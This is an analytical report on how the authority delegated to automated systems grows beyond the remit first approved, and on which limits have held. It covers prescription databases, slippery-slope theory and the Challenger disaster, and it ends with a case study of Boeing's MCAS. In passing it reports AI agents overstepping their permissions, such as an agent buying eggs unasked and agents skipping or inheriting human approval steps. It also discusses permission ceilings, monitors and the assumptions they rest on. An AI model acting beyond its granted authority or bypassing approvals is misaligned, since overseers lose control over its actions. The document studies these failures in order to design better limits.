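# Gradual creep in the authority delegated to AI systems, and the limits that have held

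## What authority creep is and how to tell whether a limit held

Authority creep is the gradual growth of what an automated system may decide or do beyond what its approvers first agreed to. A simple example is the prescription-monitoring databases of US states, which record which patients received which controlled drugs. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, they began as a health-care tool for prescribers. Pharmacy boards then connected nationally, and later state laws opened the records to the police. In many places the databases now serve criminal investigations, although the data in them did not have to change.

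Similar sequences turn up in aircraft controls, police cameras, intelligence law and military software, and lately in AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps, often with their user's own accounts and permissions. The people who approve such systems generally know this can happen. They give each system a *remit*, meaning the tasks, data and powers it has on approval, and attach *limits*, meaning rules or mechanisms meant to keep it within that remit. Some limits have stopped people who badly wanted to get past them, while others lasted only until the first serious request. Companies and governments now propose the same kinds of limits for AI, so it matters which ones held, which failed, and why.

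### Function creep and authority creep

The older term *function creep* describes a system, or the data in it, coming to serve purposes other than the original one. Hundreds of publications use the phrase every year, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found no earlier paper about the concept itself when he wrote *The concept of function creep* (2021). He asked why people call some expansions "creep" and others "innovation". Gradual growth alone cannot explain the difference, since much of it worries nobody.

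Koops defines creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The *proper activity* is what the system is supposed to do. A *transformative* change is a change of kind, and an *imperceptible* one looks like more of the same, so people don't have the argument about it that they otherwise would. On this account, creep differs from innovation because that argument is missing. In the prescription databases, police access can look like one more class of user on a list that had already grown, but it is a different kind of use, because doctors look up patients to treat them and detectives look them up to build a case.

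The example also shows how definitions of function creep differ. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of AI in state and county welfare systems, describes function creep as expansion without an explicit decision. Legislatures explicitly decided to give the police access, so by that definition the databases are not an example of it. Koops's definition can include them, because legislators can vote openly for a step and still treat it as routine. Authority creep covers expansion with or without an explicit decision. It requires only that the system's powers have outgrown its remit in small steps, whether or not anyone noticed.

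Arif Kornweitz raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that it is a mistake to treat creep as an exception in algorithmic systems, because their makers build them for reuse. A system that controls workers' access to a site can also track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz also argues that powerful interests usually decide what a system's proper purpose is.

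Using the approved remit as the baseline deals with part of this. The remit is on record, so one can compare a system with it without deciding what the system ought to be for. The comparison fails where the remit is so loose that nothing falls outside it, and Kornweitz notes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies come close to that. Creep does seem to be normal, which makes the limits more interesting than the creep.

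Writers on AI agents have begun to coin terms for authority creep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "authority drift" to describe how a permission passed along a chain of software tools can end up broader, harder to trace to a person or longer-lasting than the one originally granted. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, including "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions that a user gave for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. They distinguish this from an agent overstepping within a single task. OpenAI's Operator agent overstepped in this way when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. This was a breach rather than authority creep, because the agent went beyond the request but its standing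 permissions had not grown.

Authority also differs from capability. A better model can do more as soon as it is installed, but it has no more authority until somebody grants it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds on this distinction and adds that the human workers whom agents replace may hold back from something they are able and formally permitted to do, because it would be inappropriate or would breach a professional duty. This restraint, which was never part of the permission system, did much to keep delegated authority tolerable among people. Software has no career to protect or profession to answer to, so formal limits on agents have to prevent more.

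### Three things that can grow

The *purposes* a system serves can multiply, as they did with the prescription databases. This is called function creep, and it can happen to a system that takes no action of its own.

The *actions* a system may take can also expand while its purpose stays the same. A customer-service program that recommends refunds may later get the power to issue them. It still handles refunds, but when it makes a mistake, it now pays out money instead of giving bad advice.

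Authority can also creep through growth in the *share of decisions that no person reviews*. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as the amount an agent completes between one point of human involvement and the next. That amount can grow without anyone granting the agent more authority. One of their cases is a Tesla driver who had regularly used Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, for months. On the driver's last trip, the system was engaged for 37 of 41 minutes. It gave 13 warnings in that time, six of them audible, and the driver held the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. The car then went under a lorry that was crossing the highway. Autopilot's purpose and permitted actions had not changed, but the driver had stopped supervising it.

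This last kind of growth is the hardest to document. A change of purpose usually appears in a policy or statute, and a new power appears in a list of permissions, but a decline in reviewers' attention leaves very little record. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely describe approval requirements consistently enough to compare, so they sorted cases only into low and high autonomy.

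### The kinds of limit

A *purpose limit* is a rule that people may use data or a system only for stated purposes. The best-known example is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which bars organisations that collect personal data for particular purposes from processing it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible.

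A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. A *re-approval trigger* requires a fresh review when a specified change occurs, such as a new software version or a new group of users.

*Required human approval* means that an action can't go ahead until a person agrees to it. A *public pledge* is an organisation's announced promise not to do something, either at all or until it meets some condition. The pledge's force comes from the damage to the organisation's reputation, or sometimes the legal consequences, that would follow from breaking it.

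A *technical cap* puts an action out of the system's reach, for instance by withholding the credentials the action needs. Telling an agent in its instructions not to do something is much weaker. Wang and colleagues observe that such a prohibition arrives through the same channel as every other request, and the agent weighs it against the rest. One strict form of cap is a *permission ceiling*, a fixed upper bound on what an agent may do, whatever its record. Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, designed one for agents that pick up new skills and tools after deployment. Below the ceiling, evidence of good performance can earn the agent more authority, but no evidence that the agent itself produces can raise the ceiling. Zhang proves that changes in the agent cannot carry its protected effects past the ceiling, given four assumptions:

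- every action passes through the monitor
- the monitor's model of what actions do leaves out no relevant effect
- an agent that hands work on never passes along more authority than it holds
- nothing tampers with the monitor

The proof is only as good as those assumptions are in a real deployment.

All six kinds are, to some degree, *precommitment devices*, meaning steps taken now that make it harder to change course later or penalize doing so. Their strength varies greatly.

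### When a limit counts as having held

A limit that nobody has broken may be strong, or it may never have stopped anyone from doing what they wanted. The lack of violations, which people often cite in a limit's defence, is therefore weak evidence. The same problem arises with treaties. By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had observed that states mostly comply with international agreements, even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was not the main problem. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted the observation but disputed the conclusion. States may comply because they signed treaties that required little more than they would have done anyway.

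Constitutional lawyers face a similar problem. *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint* (Bradley and Morrison 2013) examines how law could constrain a US president in areas that courts seldom review and where past practice helps to settle what the president may do. A president's compliance doesn't by itself show that the law was a constraint, because the president may not have wanted to do anything it forbids.

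The test for every limit in the cases that follow is therefore a demanding one. A limit held only if someone wanted to pass it and was refused. The someone may be a minister, a police force or a product team. With a technical cap it can be the software itself, attempting an action that the cap blocks. A sunset clause meets the test if somebody sought a renewal and the power lapsed anyway. Each limit gets one of four results:

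- *Refused-and-held*: there was a real attempt to pass the limit, it met a refusal, and the system stayed inside its remit.
- *Never tested*: the limit is in place, and there is no record of anyone trying to pass it.
- *Openly lifted*: whoever had the power to change or remove the limit did so, and did it in view.
- *Emptied*: the limit is still written down but no longer constrains what anyone does.

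The restriction of the prescription databases to health-care users was openly lifted, state by state.

The test can overlook strong limits, because it classes a rule so solid that nobody bothers to challenge it as never tested, just like a rule that nobody had any reason to challenge. Sometimes there is evidence that people wanted to delegate more authority and gave up the idea because of the rule. Usually there is none, and guessing at motives would repeat the error that Downs and colleagues described. The results also apply only to the period studied, since a limit that holds against one request can give way at the next.

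Calling a limit "openly lifted" doesn't imply blame either. The original remit may have been too narrow, and a public decision to widen it at least allows the debate that Koops found missing from function creep. An emptied limit is worse in this respect, because outsiders continue to rely on it. Human approval requirements are especially prone to being emptied. Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step fails: the agent skips it, the step is missing for the one operation that mattered, the agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or the approver starts approving requests without scrutiny. In each case the organisation can still truthfully report that it has an approval step.

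### Four features of every limit

For each case, this report also records four features of the limit that might explain how well it held, because results alone would not help anyone design a better limit.

It matters most whether the body that a limit restrains can also remove it. Zhang's ceiling restrains the agent, but the user issues it, and nothing in the proof prevents the user from issuing a higher one later.

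*The default on inaction* is what happens to a power if nobody makes a decision about it. A power with a sunset clause ends, while most software permissions continue. Wang and colleagues trace overextended authority to grants that stay available after conditions have changed, with nobody renewing or narrowing them.

*Whether outsiders can see a breach.* Kornweitz describes the reaction when the World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analytics firm with ties to US intelligence. The programme said Palantir had no access to that data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the government would suspect them of passing information to the Americans. A limit that outsiders cannot check does little to protect people from suspicion, even when it is working.

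Whoever holds the authority that a limit restrains may lose money, speed or a contract by keeping the limit, and the loss can grow long after the limit was set. Keeping it can also harm other people. One proposal that Kornweitz discusses would have police prediction software halt whenever a new use seemed incompatible with its purpose, and wait for a person to clear it. Kornweitz objects that a halt can hurt the people whose data is in such a system, for example if they need it to run before they can get their documents.

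Proposals for new limits tend to address some of these features and omit others. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) concerns a national identity system for AI agents in China, in which the authorities could trace an anonymous agent to the person behind it. To keep that power from spreading from court cases to routine surveillance, the paper recommends an independent oversight body with real enforcement power, periodic review with sunset provisions, and published statistics on tracing. These safeguards address who controls the limit, the default, and visibility, but not what the authorities would give up by leaving the power unused.

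The cases that follow were chosen because courts, investigators, journalists or the organisations themselves left enough of a record to show who asked for what and who refused. They are not a representative sample, since limits that worked or failed quietly seldom leave such a record. The share of these limits that failed is therefore not a failure rate for limits in general. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own 695 incidents, whose counts reflect what people reported rather than how often agents fail.

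## Why each step looks justified

Authority creep rarely requires bad faith. Someone asks for a modest extension of what a system may do and gives a reason, and a reviewer who considers the request in isolation finds the reason good enough. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so slippery slopes in those fields are primarily series of arguments. The puzzle is how a series of acceptable arguments can lead to an outcome that the same people would have rejected at the start.

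### How one decision makes the next one easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) uses the term "slippery slope" for any case where decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later adopt decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even when A and B are easy to tell apart, because the people who decide later may not want to draw the line between them.

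In the simplest mechanism, a first step A *lowers the cost* of a later step B. Volokh imagines a vote on putting police cameras on street lamps, where a proposal needs 55% to pass. Of the voters, 20% object to any police video. Another 20% would accept cameras if the police recycle the tapes quickly and don't use face recognition. The other 60% would like cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much, so the full system fails with 42% and the modest system passes with 56%. A few years later the cameras are already installed, so cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their opinion of surveillance. A vote to take the cameras down would fail, because the people who objected only to the cost see no point in wasting cameras already bought.

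This works only if much of the opposition to B was about how expensive or difficult it would be, and A has already made it less so. With a gun register, for example, the police would know whose homes to search if a ban followed, and the register may also give them legal grounds for a warrant. One defence that Volokh mentions is to keep B expensive on purpose, for instance by buying cameras that are incompatible with face-recognition technology.

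First steps can also *change attitudes*. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of emails and web pages in 2001, the two sides argued over how closely it resembled the phone case, and few people asked whether the phone case had been right. Volokh thinks it is often reasonable for people to take existing law as evidence of what is proper, since most can't work out every policy question for themselves. The effect should be strongest where people have no firm views, the subject looks technical and they trust the institution that took the first step. Decisions about software permissions often meet all three conditions.

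People may also remember a different reason from the one that persuaded them. A city might accept red-light cameras on the narrow principle that the police may film people who are breaking the law. Years later, an advocate of city-wide cameras can cite the red-light cameras as proof that the police may film anything in public.

Appeals to *equal treatment* can succeed when some people dislike a compromise more than either extreme. Volokh's example is a state that funds only public schools. In a direct vote, a plan to fund all private schools gets 50% and fails. A plan to fund only secular private schools gets 60% and passes. Once it is in place, some voters who wanted no private funding decide that excluding religious schools is worse than including them, and the wider plan now gets 60%. The equivalent in an organisation is a second team asking for a permission that the first team already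 has. Fine distinctions also take work to administer, which gives managers another reason to drop them.

Finally, people *tolerate small changes*. They have limited time, so they save it for large proposals and defer to experts on the rest. They also don't want to look petty by objecting. Journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Volokh quotes Aristotle's description of the fallacy: "if each part is little, then the whole is little." This tolerance mostly helps changes backed by determined supporters or respected institutions. Volokh concedes that the effect can also reverse, because people who hate every tax rise may resist ten small rises more than one large one.

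Volokh's voting figures are hypothetical. He calls for historical research but warns that it is often hard to tell whether A caused B or B would have happened anyway. He shows that each mechanism can work, and under what conditions, but does not estimate how often it does.

### How a warning becomes routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the sequence of approvals that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. For years, hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept the erosion, a process she named the *normalization of deviance*. She found no misconduct behind the decision to keep flying. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after it was struck during launch by insulating foam, which had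 also been coming off for years.

The shuttle's designers had expected neither problem, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same pattern in both. After the first incident, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. They then treated further damage of the same kind as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted. Every safe return added to the agency's "experience base", which the Board compares to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger deviations.

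The official risk ratings moved the same way. NASA first gave the booster joint its highest criticality rating, later lowered that rating, and closed the problem in its reporting system in the month before Challenger's launch. After a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses from the same place and postponed the deadline for a fix until after what became Columbia's last flight.

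NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, when a fault clearly threatened the vehicle. The signals from the seals and the foam were more ambiguous, and Vaughan's *System Effects* sorts them by how they misled people. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow one with damage. Some seemed weak, because they came from conditions that looked unlikely to recur, such as extreme cold in Florida. Others came so often that they became routine.

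The pre-launch reviews were formal, adversarial and open to all, but reviewers still approved the pattern. They depended on the project groups for data and analysis. The agency funded the internal safety organisation that was supposed to check it, and that organisation could not run its own tests. Staff had followed every rule and took this as assurance that the shuttle was safe.

The two accounts are not independent, since Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, and they concern tolerated damage rather than delegated power. But the mechanism should carry over wherever reviewers judge each request against the last one they accepted and rely on the requesters for evidence. It isn't inevitable, however; in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) compares NASA with air traffic control, a hazardous system that mostly gets things right.

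### Drift under cost pressure

Authority can grow even when nobody requests more. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

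Backup safeguards hide the movement because, when a system has several layers of defence, someone can neglect one without any visible effect. Under cost pressure, the layers therefore tend to decay. How safe one person's shortcut is then depends on the shortcuts other people have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people, each trying to save money in their own area, had made decisions about its equipment, loading, passenger numbers, docking and schedule, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

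This account fits the growth in unreviewed decisions better than Volokh's does, because a reviewer who skims one more request isn't voting for anything. *Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention in people asked to approve many routine actions, is an example of this drift. Such drift requires steady pressure and a boundary that the people near it can't see.

Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies, because people adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, and a safety campaign works only while somebody keeps pushing it. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. The evidence for the theory comes largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the theory into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. That supports the theory's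 internal logic, but a simulation built from the theory can't show that real organisations behave as it predicts.

### Why powers are easier to grant than to withdraw

Once a power exists, people come to depend on it. Volokh observes that a new public programme creates two interest groups with a stake in its growth, its beneficiaries and its employees. Similarly, teams build their work around a software system's new permission and can list exactly what they would lose without it. The people who would be spared a future accident by its removal don't argue for removing it, because they don't know who they are.

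Removing a power also tends to be nobody's responsibility. A request for a new power comes from someone who wants it, but often nobody in particular wants an old one removed, and it stays in place unless someone acts. An employee who proposes removing a permission takes the blame if something breaks and gets little credit if nothing does. Evaluations can also favor keeping a power. Volokh notes that a policy's backers often play a leading part in judging it, and that its benefits may be quick and easy to count while its costs are spread thinly over many people.

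The imbalance is weaker where the harm falls on an organised group that can complain. A sunset clause can partly reverse it, because the users then have to ask for the power again and somebody has to decide whether to grant it.

### Ten small steps

A reviewer can apply a sensible rule consistently and still approve far too much. Suppose the reviewer of the refund program from the previous section accepts any change that adds less than one unit of risk to the *current* system, but would refuse any proposal that took the program more than five units above its original remit. A unit might be a thousand dollars of expected losses a month. Ten requests arrive over two years, each adding 0.9 units.

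| Request | Risk it adds | Total above the remit if every request so far goes ahead | Measured against the current state (limit: under 1 per step) | Measured against the remit (limit: 5 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | accept | accept |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | accept | accept |
| 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | accept | refuse |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | accept | refuse |

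If the reviewer measures each request against the program's current state, all ten pass and the program ends up nine units above its remit. The reviewer would have refused a single request for all nine units. If the reviewer measures each request against the remit instead, the sixth fails and the program stays 4.5 units above it.

If a rule accepts every step that adds less than *e*, then *n* steps can add almost *n* × *e*. The rule doesn't limit *n*, so the total has no upper bound. A rule that rejects any step that would take the running total above *T* does limit the total, however many steps people request and however small each one is.

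The arithmetic assumes that risks add up, but they can also interact. Letting the program read customers' emails may be fairly harmless, and so may letting it pay small refunds. With both powers, it can pay a refund because of a false claim in an email. A reviewer who looks at each request separately will miss this. Measuring against the remit helps here too, because the reviewer has to assess all the added powers together.

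The cumulative rule is harder to run because somebody has to keep the original remit on file and maintain the total. The sixth request will also provoke an argument, because it is no riskier than the fifth and the team behind it can fairly ask why the fifth team got a yes. This is Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism. The only answer is that earlier requests have used up the allowance. The reviewer can still raise the ceiling from 5 to 10, but has to do so openly, as a separate decision about the total.

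### Binding a later decision

People who foresee these pressures can try to act in advance. The usual model is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a central motif of his work. In *The odyssey of Jon Elster*, O'Leary (1987) describes Ulysses as imperfectly rational, meaning that he predicts his own weakness of will and takes precautions against it. Many writers have similarly described constitutions as a people's protection against its own future bad decisions.

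Elster later had doubts about applying the idea to politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the change to his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian who had objected that political actors set out to constrain others, never themselves. Elster finds this overstated, but more accurate than the idea that a constitution is mainly a way for people to restrain themselves. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

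The revision matters for any organisation that announces a limit on itself. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they follow his earlier order to tie him up and ignore him when he later wants to be released. A company's employees usually have to follow the later order, because they work for the current management, whatever an earlier one promised.

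People can break promises for reasons other than weakness of will. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a rational, well-meaning government can face *time inconsistency*, which means that the best plan today may include a future action that will no longer be the best choice when its time comes. In one of their examples, a government wants no houses on a flood plain and says it won't build flood defences there. If people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People know this in advance, so they build on the flood plain and the government pays for the defences.

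A company that says its system will never have a certain power can also end up granting it, even if nobody involved is weak or greedy. If product teams and customers expect the company to give way, they will design their work around that power, and refusing it will then do more damage than it would have done at the start.

Time inconsistency also helps explain why a rule only weakly constrains a body that can rewrite it. Repealing the rule takes some trouble, perhaps a meeting, an announcement and some embarrassment. The rule constrains the body only while the gain from going past the limit is too small to justify that trouble, and the gain can keep growing for years after the rule was written. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who could not repeal an established law. Such a law is a much stronger constraint, because the person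 who wants to break it cannot change it. A court or regulator can play a similar role if it does not share in the gain.

Strong limits can also make delegation easier. In Volokh's camera vote, the people who wanted only the modest system had to choose between no cameras and the risk of face recognition. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for what is lost when people reject a useful first step because they fear the next one. If a constitution reliably ruled out face recognition, these voters could safely support the cameras. A cautious reviewer of AI agents may likewise agree to more below a permission ceiling if they know the ceiling is firm.

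### When an extension is earned

Gradual extension is often the right policy. People write an AI system's remit before the system has run, when they know least about it. If the system then works well, refusing to extend the remit means ignoring what they have learned. Organisations extend authority to people in the same way. A new doctor, for example, works under close supervision, which loosens as the doctor's record grows.

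Volokh's mechanisms apply to changes that many people welcome. The United States banned employment discrimination by race, sex and religion in 1964, by age in 1967 and by disability in 1990, and Volokh finds it hard to imagine the later laws without the first. People who oppose a broad market in human organs might also change their minds after watching a limited one work well, which some would call learning and others desensitization. Volokh suggests that it makes sense for someone who opposes B to support A, even though A might lead to B, if they have reason to doubt their objection to B and are fairly confident that any experience that persuades other people would persuade them too.

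Rigid limits also do harm when they keep out a system that would do a job better than the current arrangement, because people depend on that job. Tight rules can also make work less safe. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". He adds that excessive margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure, and that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, while technology changes much faster. An overly strict limit may therefore lose its effect when a looser one might have held.

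Critics of slippery-slope reasoning add that a society able to stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh replies that the people deciding later may no longer want to. This is a good reply when the first step has only changed costs or habits, but a weaker one when the step has produced good evidence, because good evidence should change what people want.

Learning and creep can produce the same list of approvals, so telling them apart requires looking at the evidence. In the refund example, suppose the first five extensions run for a year and the results justify cutting the estimated risk from 0.9 to 0.4 units each, both for those five and for the five still to come. The ten steps now total 4 units, below the ceiling of 5, so all ten can go ahead. This is learning, because the reviewer used the results to revise the whole total. In creep, the reviewer counts the risk of the first five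 steps as zero because they are already in place.

A good record also has to be longer when the possible harm is greater. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If every launch carried an independent 12% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so the record was compatible with a risk few people would have accepted.

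The record must also cover the conditions that the new authority will bring. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that on the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers had no test data on how cold affected O-ring erosion. Similarly, if the refund program has made good recommendations for a year while employees checked them, nobody yet knows what fraudsters will do once it pays refunds automatically. Near misses should count against extending authority. Vaughan recounts that the commission that investigated Challenger found NASA had accepted growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

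It also matters who judges the results, and when they choose the test. Volokh advises opponents of B to negotiate a sound evaluation while A is still under debate, because they have more bargaining power then. He says they should also ask whether some other trend could explain an apparent success. For an AI system, this would mean writing down before each extension what result would lead to a refusal or a withdrawal, and having the assessment done by people who don't depend on the requesting team for data or budget. If the reviewers have never refused or withdrawn anything, their approvals are weak evidence that the system earned its authority, although they may have seen only good requests.

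## Boeing's MCAS: a flight-control function that gained authority during design

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for a manoeuvre that airline flights almost never involve, then gave it much more authority during flight testing. When the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the plane in March 2017, the safety assessment still covered the earlier version. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

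Two investigations reconstructed the design history. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of a panel that the FAA convened from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Democratic staff in Congress wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called that report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The two accounts agree on the main design changes, but the committee judges motives more harshly.

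### What MCAS was for

In 2011, with Airbus offering a more fuel-efficient rival, Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger new engines had to go further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the plane handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls.

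The problem showed up in the wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre that the FAA requires. As pilots pulled back on the control column, they felt its resistance decrease, although the rules call for a smooth transition. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when those did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail. The larger surface in front of them, the horizontal stabilizer, also pivots. Pilots normally use it to *trim* the plane, which means setting it so the plane holds a steady attitude without constant pressure on the column. MCAS moved the stabilizer to tip the nose down. If the stabilizer moves far enough, it can overpower the elevators, so pulling on the column no longer raises the nose.

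### How its authority grew

The first version of MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the G-force, the extra load on a plane in a hard turn, were high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not trigger it in ordinary flight, because the G-force would be too low.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it new. The committee acknowledged that some of Boeing's communications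 did so, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers gave MCAS no special attention because Boeing had presented it as an addition to Speed Trim.

In early 2016, test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. MCAS already existed, so extending it was an obvious remedy. This is a case of Volokh's first mechanism, in which one step makes the next one easier. The programme's senior leaders approved the extension on 30 March 2016.

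A plane can approach a stall in straight flight, with no extra G-force. The new version of MCAS had to work in that situation, so Boeing stopped requiring high G-force as a second trigger. A high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At lower speeds, air pushes less on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect.

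Boeing did not update the safety assessment for any of these changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds could not make matters worse. But the size of the stabilizer movement had also changed, which changed the pilot's role in keeping the plane safe. Boeing's reasoning is plausible only for a movement of a given size, which has more effect at high speed.

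MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, the movement ended after 2.2 seconds, which limited the damage even if the pilot was slow to respond. Under the later limit of 2.5 degrees, the full movement took 9.3 seconds, so limiting the damage depended on the pilot stepping in. After four seconds the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing considered manageable, but it would keep moving if the pilot took longer.

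Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. Boeing says it told regulators "on numerous occasions" that the operating range now included low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the expanded function in flight tests. The review panel found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. Both accounts can be true, because information about MCAS reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments.

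The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight. In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting that month concluded that other systems would also react to such a failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was needed. Boeing did not pass these concerns on to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

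MCAS could also activate again if the high reading persisted. During a flight in June 2016, a test pilot noticed it working against his attempts to trim the plane. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the plane far out of trim. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, assuming the crew would restore the trim after each. It recorded this reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

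Because of this assumption, the calculation left out the total movement. Each activation was capped at 2.5 degrees, but the sum had no cap, so if the crew did not fully undo one movement, the next would add to what remained. The reviewer in the refund example similarly measured every step against the current state, with no cap on the total.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor reading. In roughly its last six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The plane fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction. In the investigators'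 simulator tests, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a correction.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add procedures for a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual. Neither that order nor the bulletin Boeing had issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 aboard. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

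Boeing had expected pilots to treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for. But the sensor failure also set off other warnings, including ones about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely after MCAS activated falsely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing's assessment had assumed.

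### Why no limit forced a fresh look

The hazard classification should have been the strongest limit. Boeing rated a false activation "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single component failure should cause a catastrophic outcome, so the higher rating would have been a strong reason to add a second sensor. Boeing had evidence for the higher rating. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether to raise the classification, because some pilots might not recognise the fault quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Two of the programme's most senior managers said they had not known of it.

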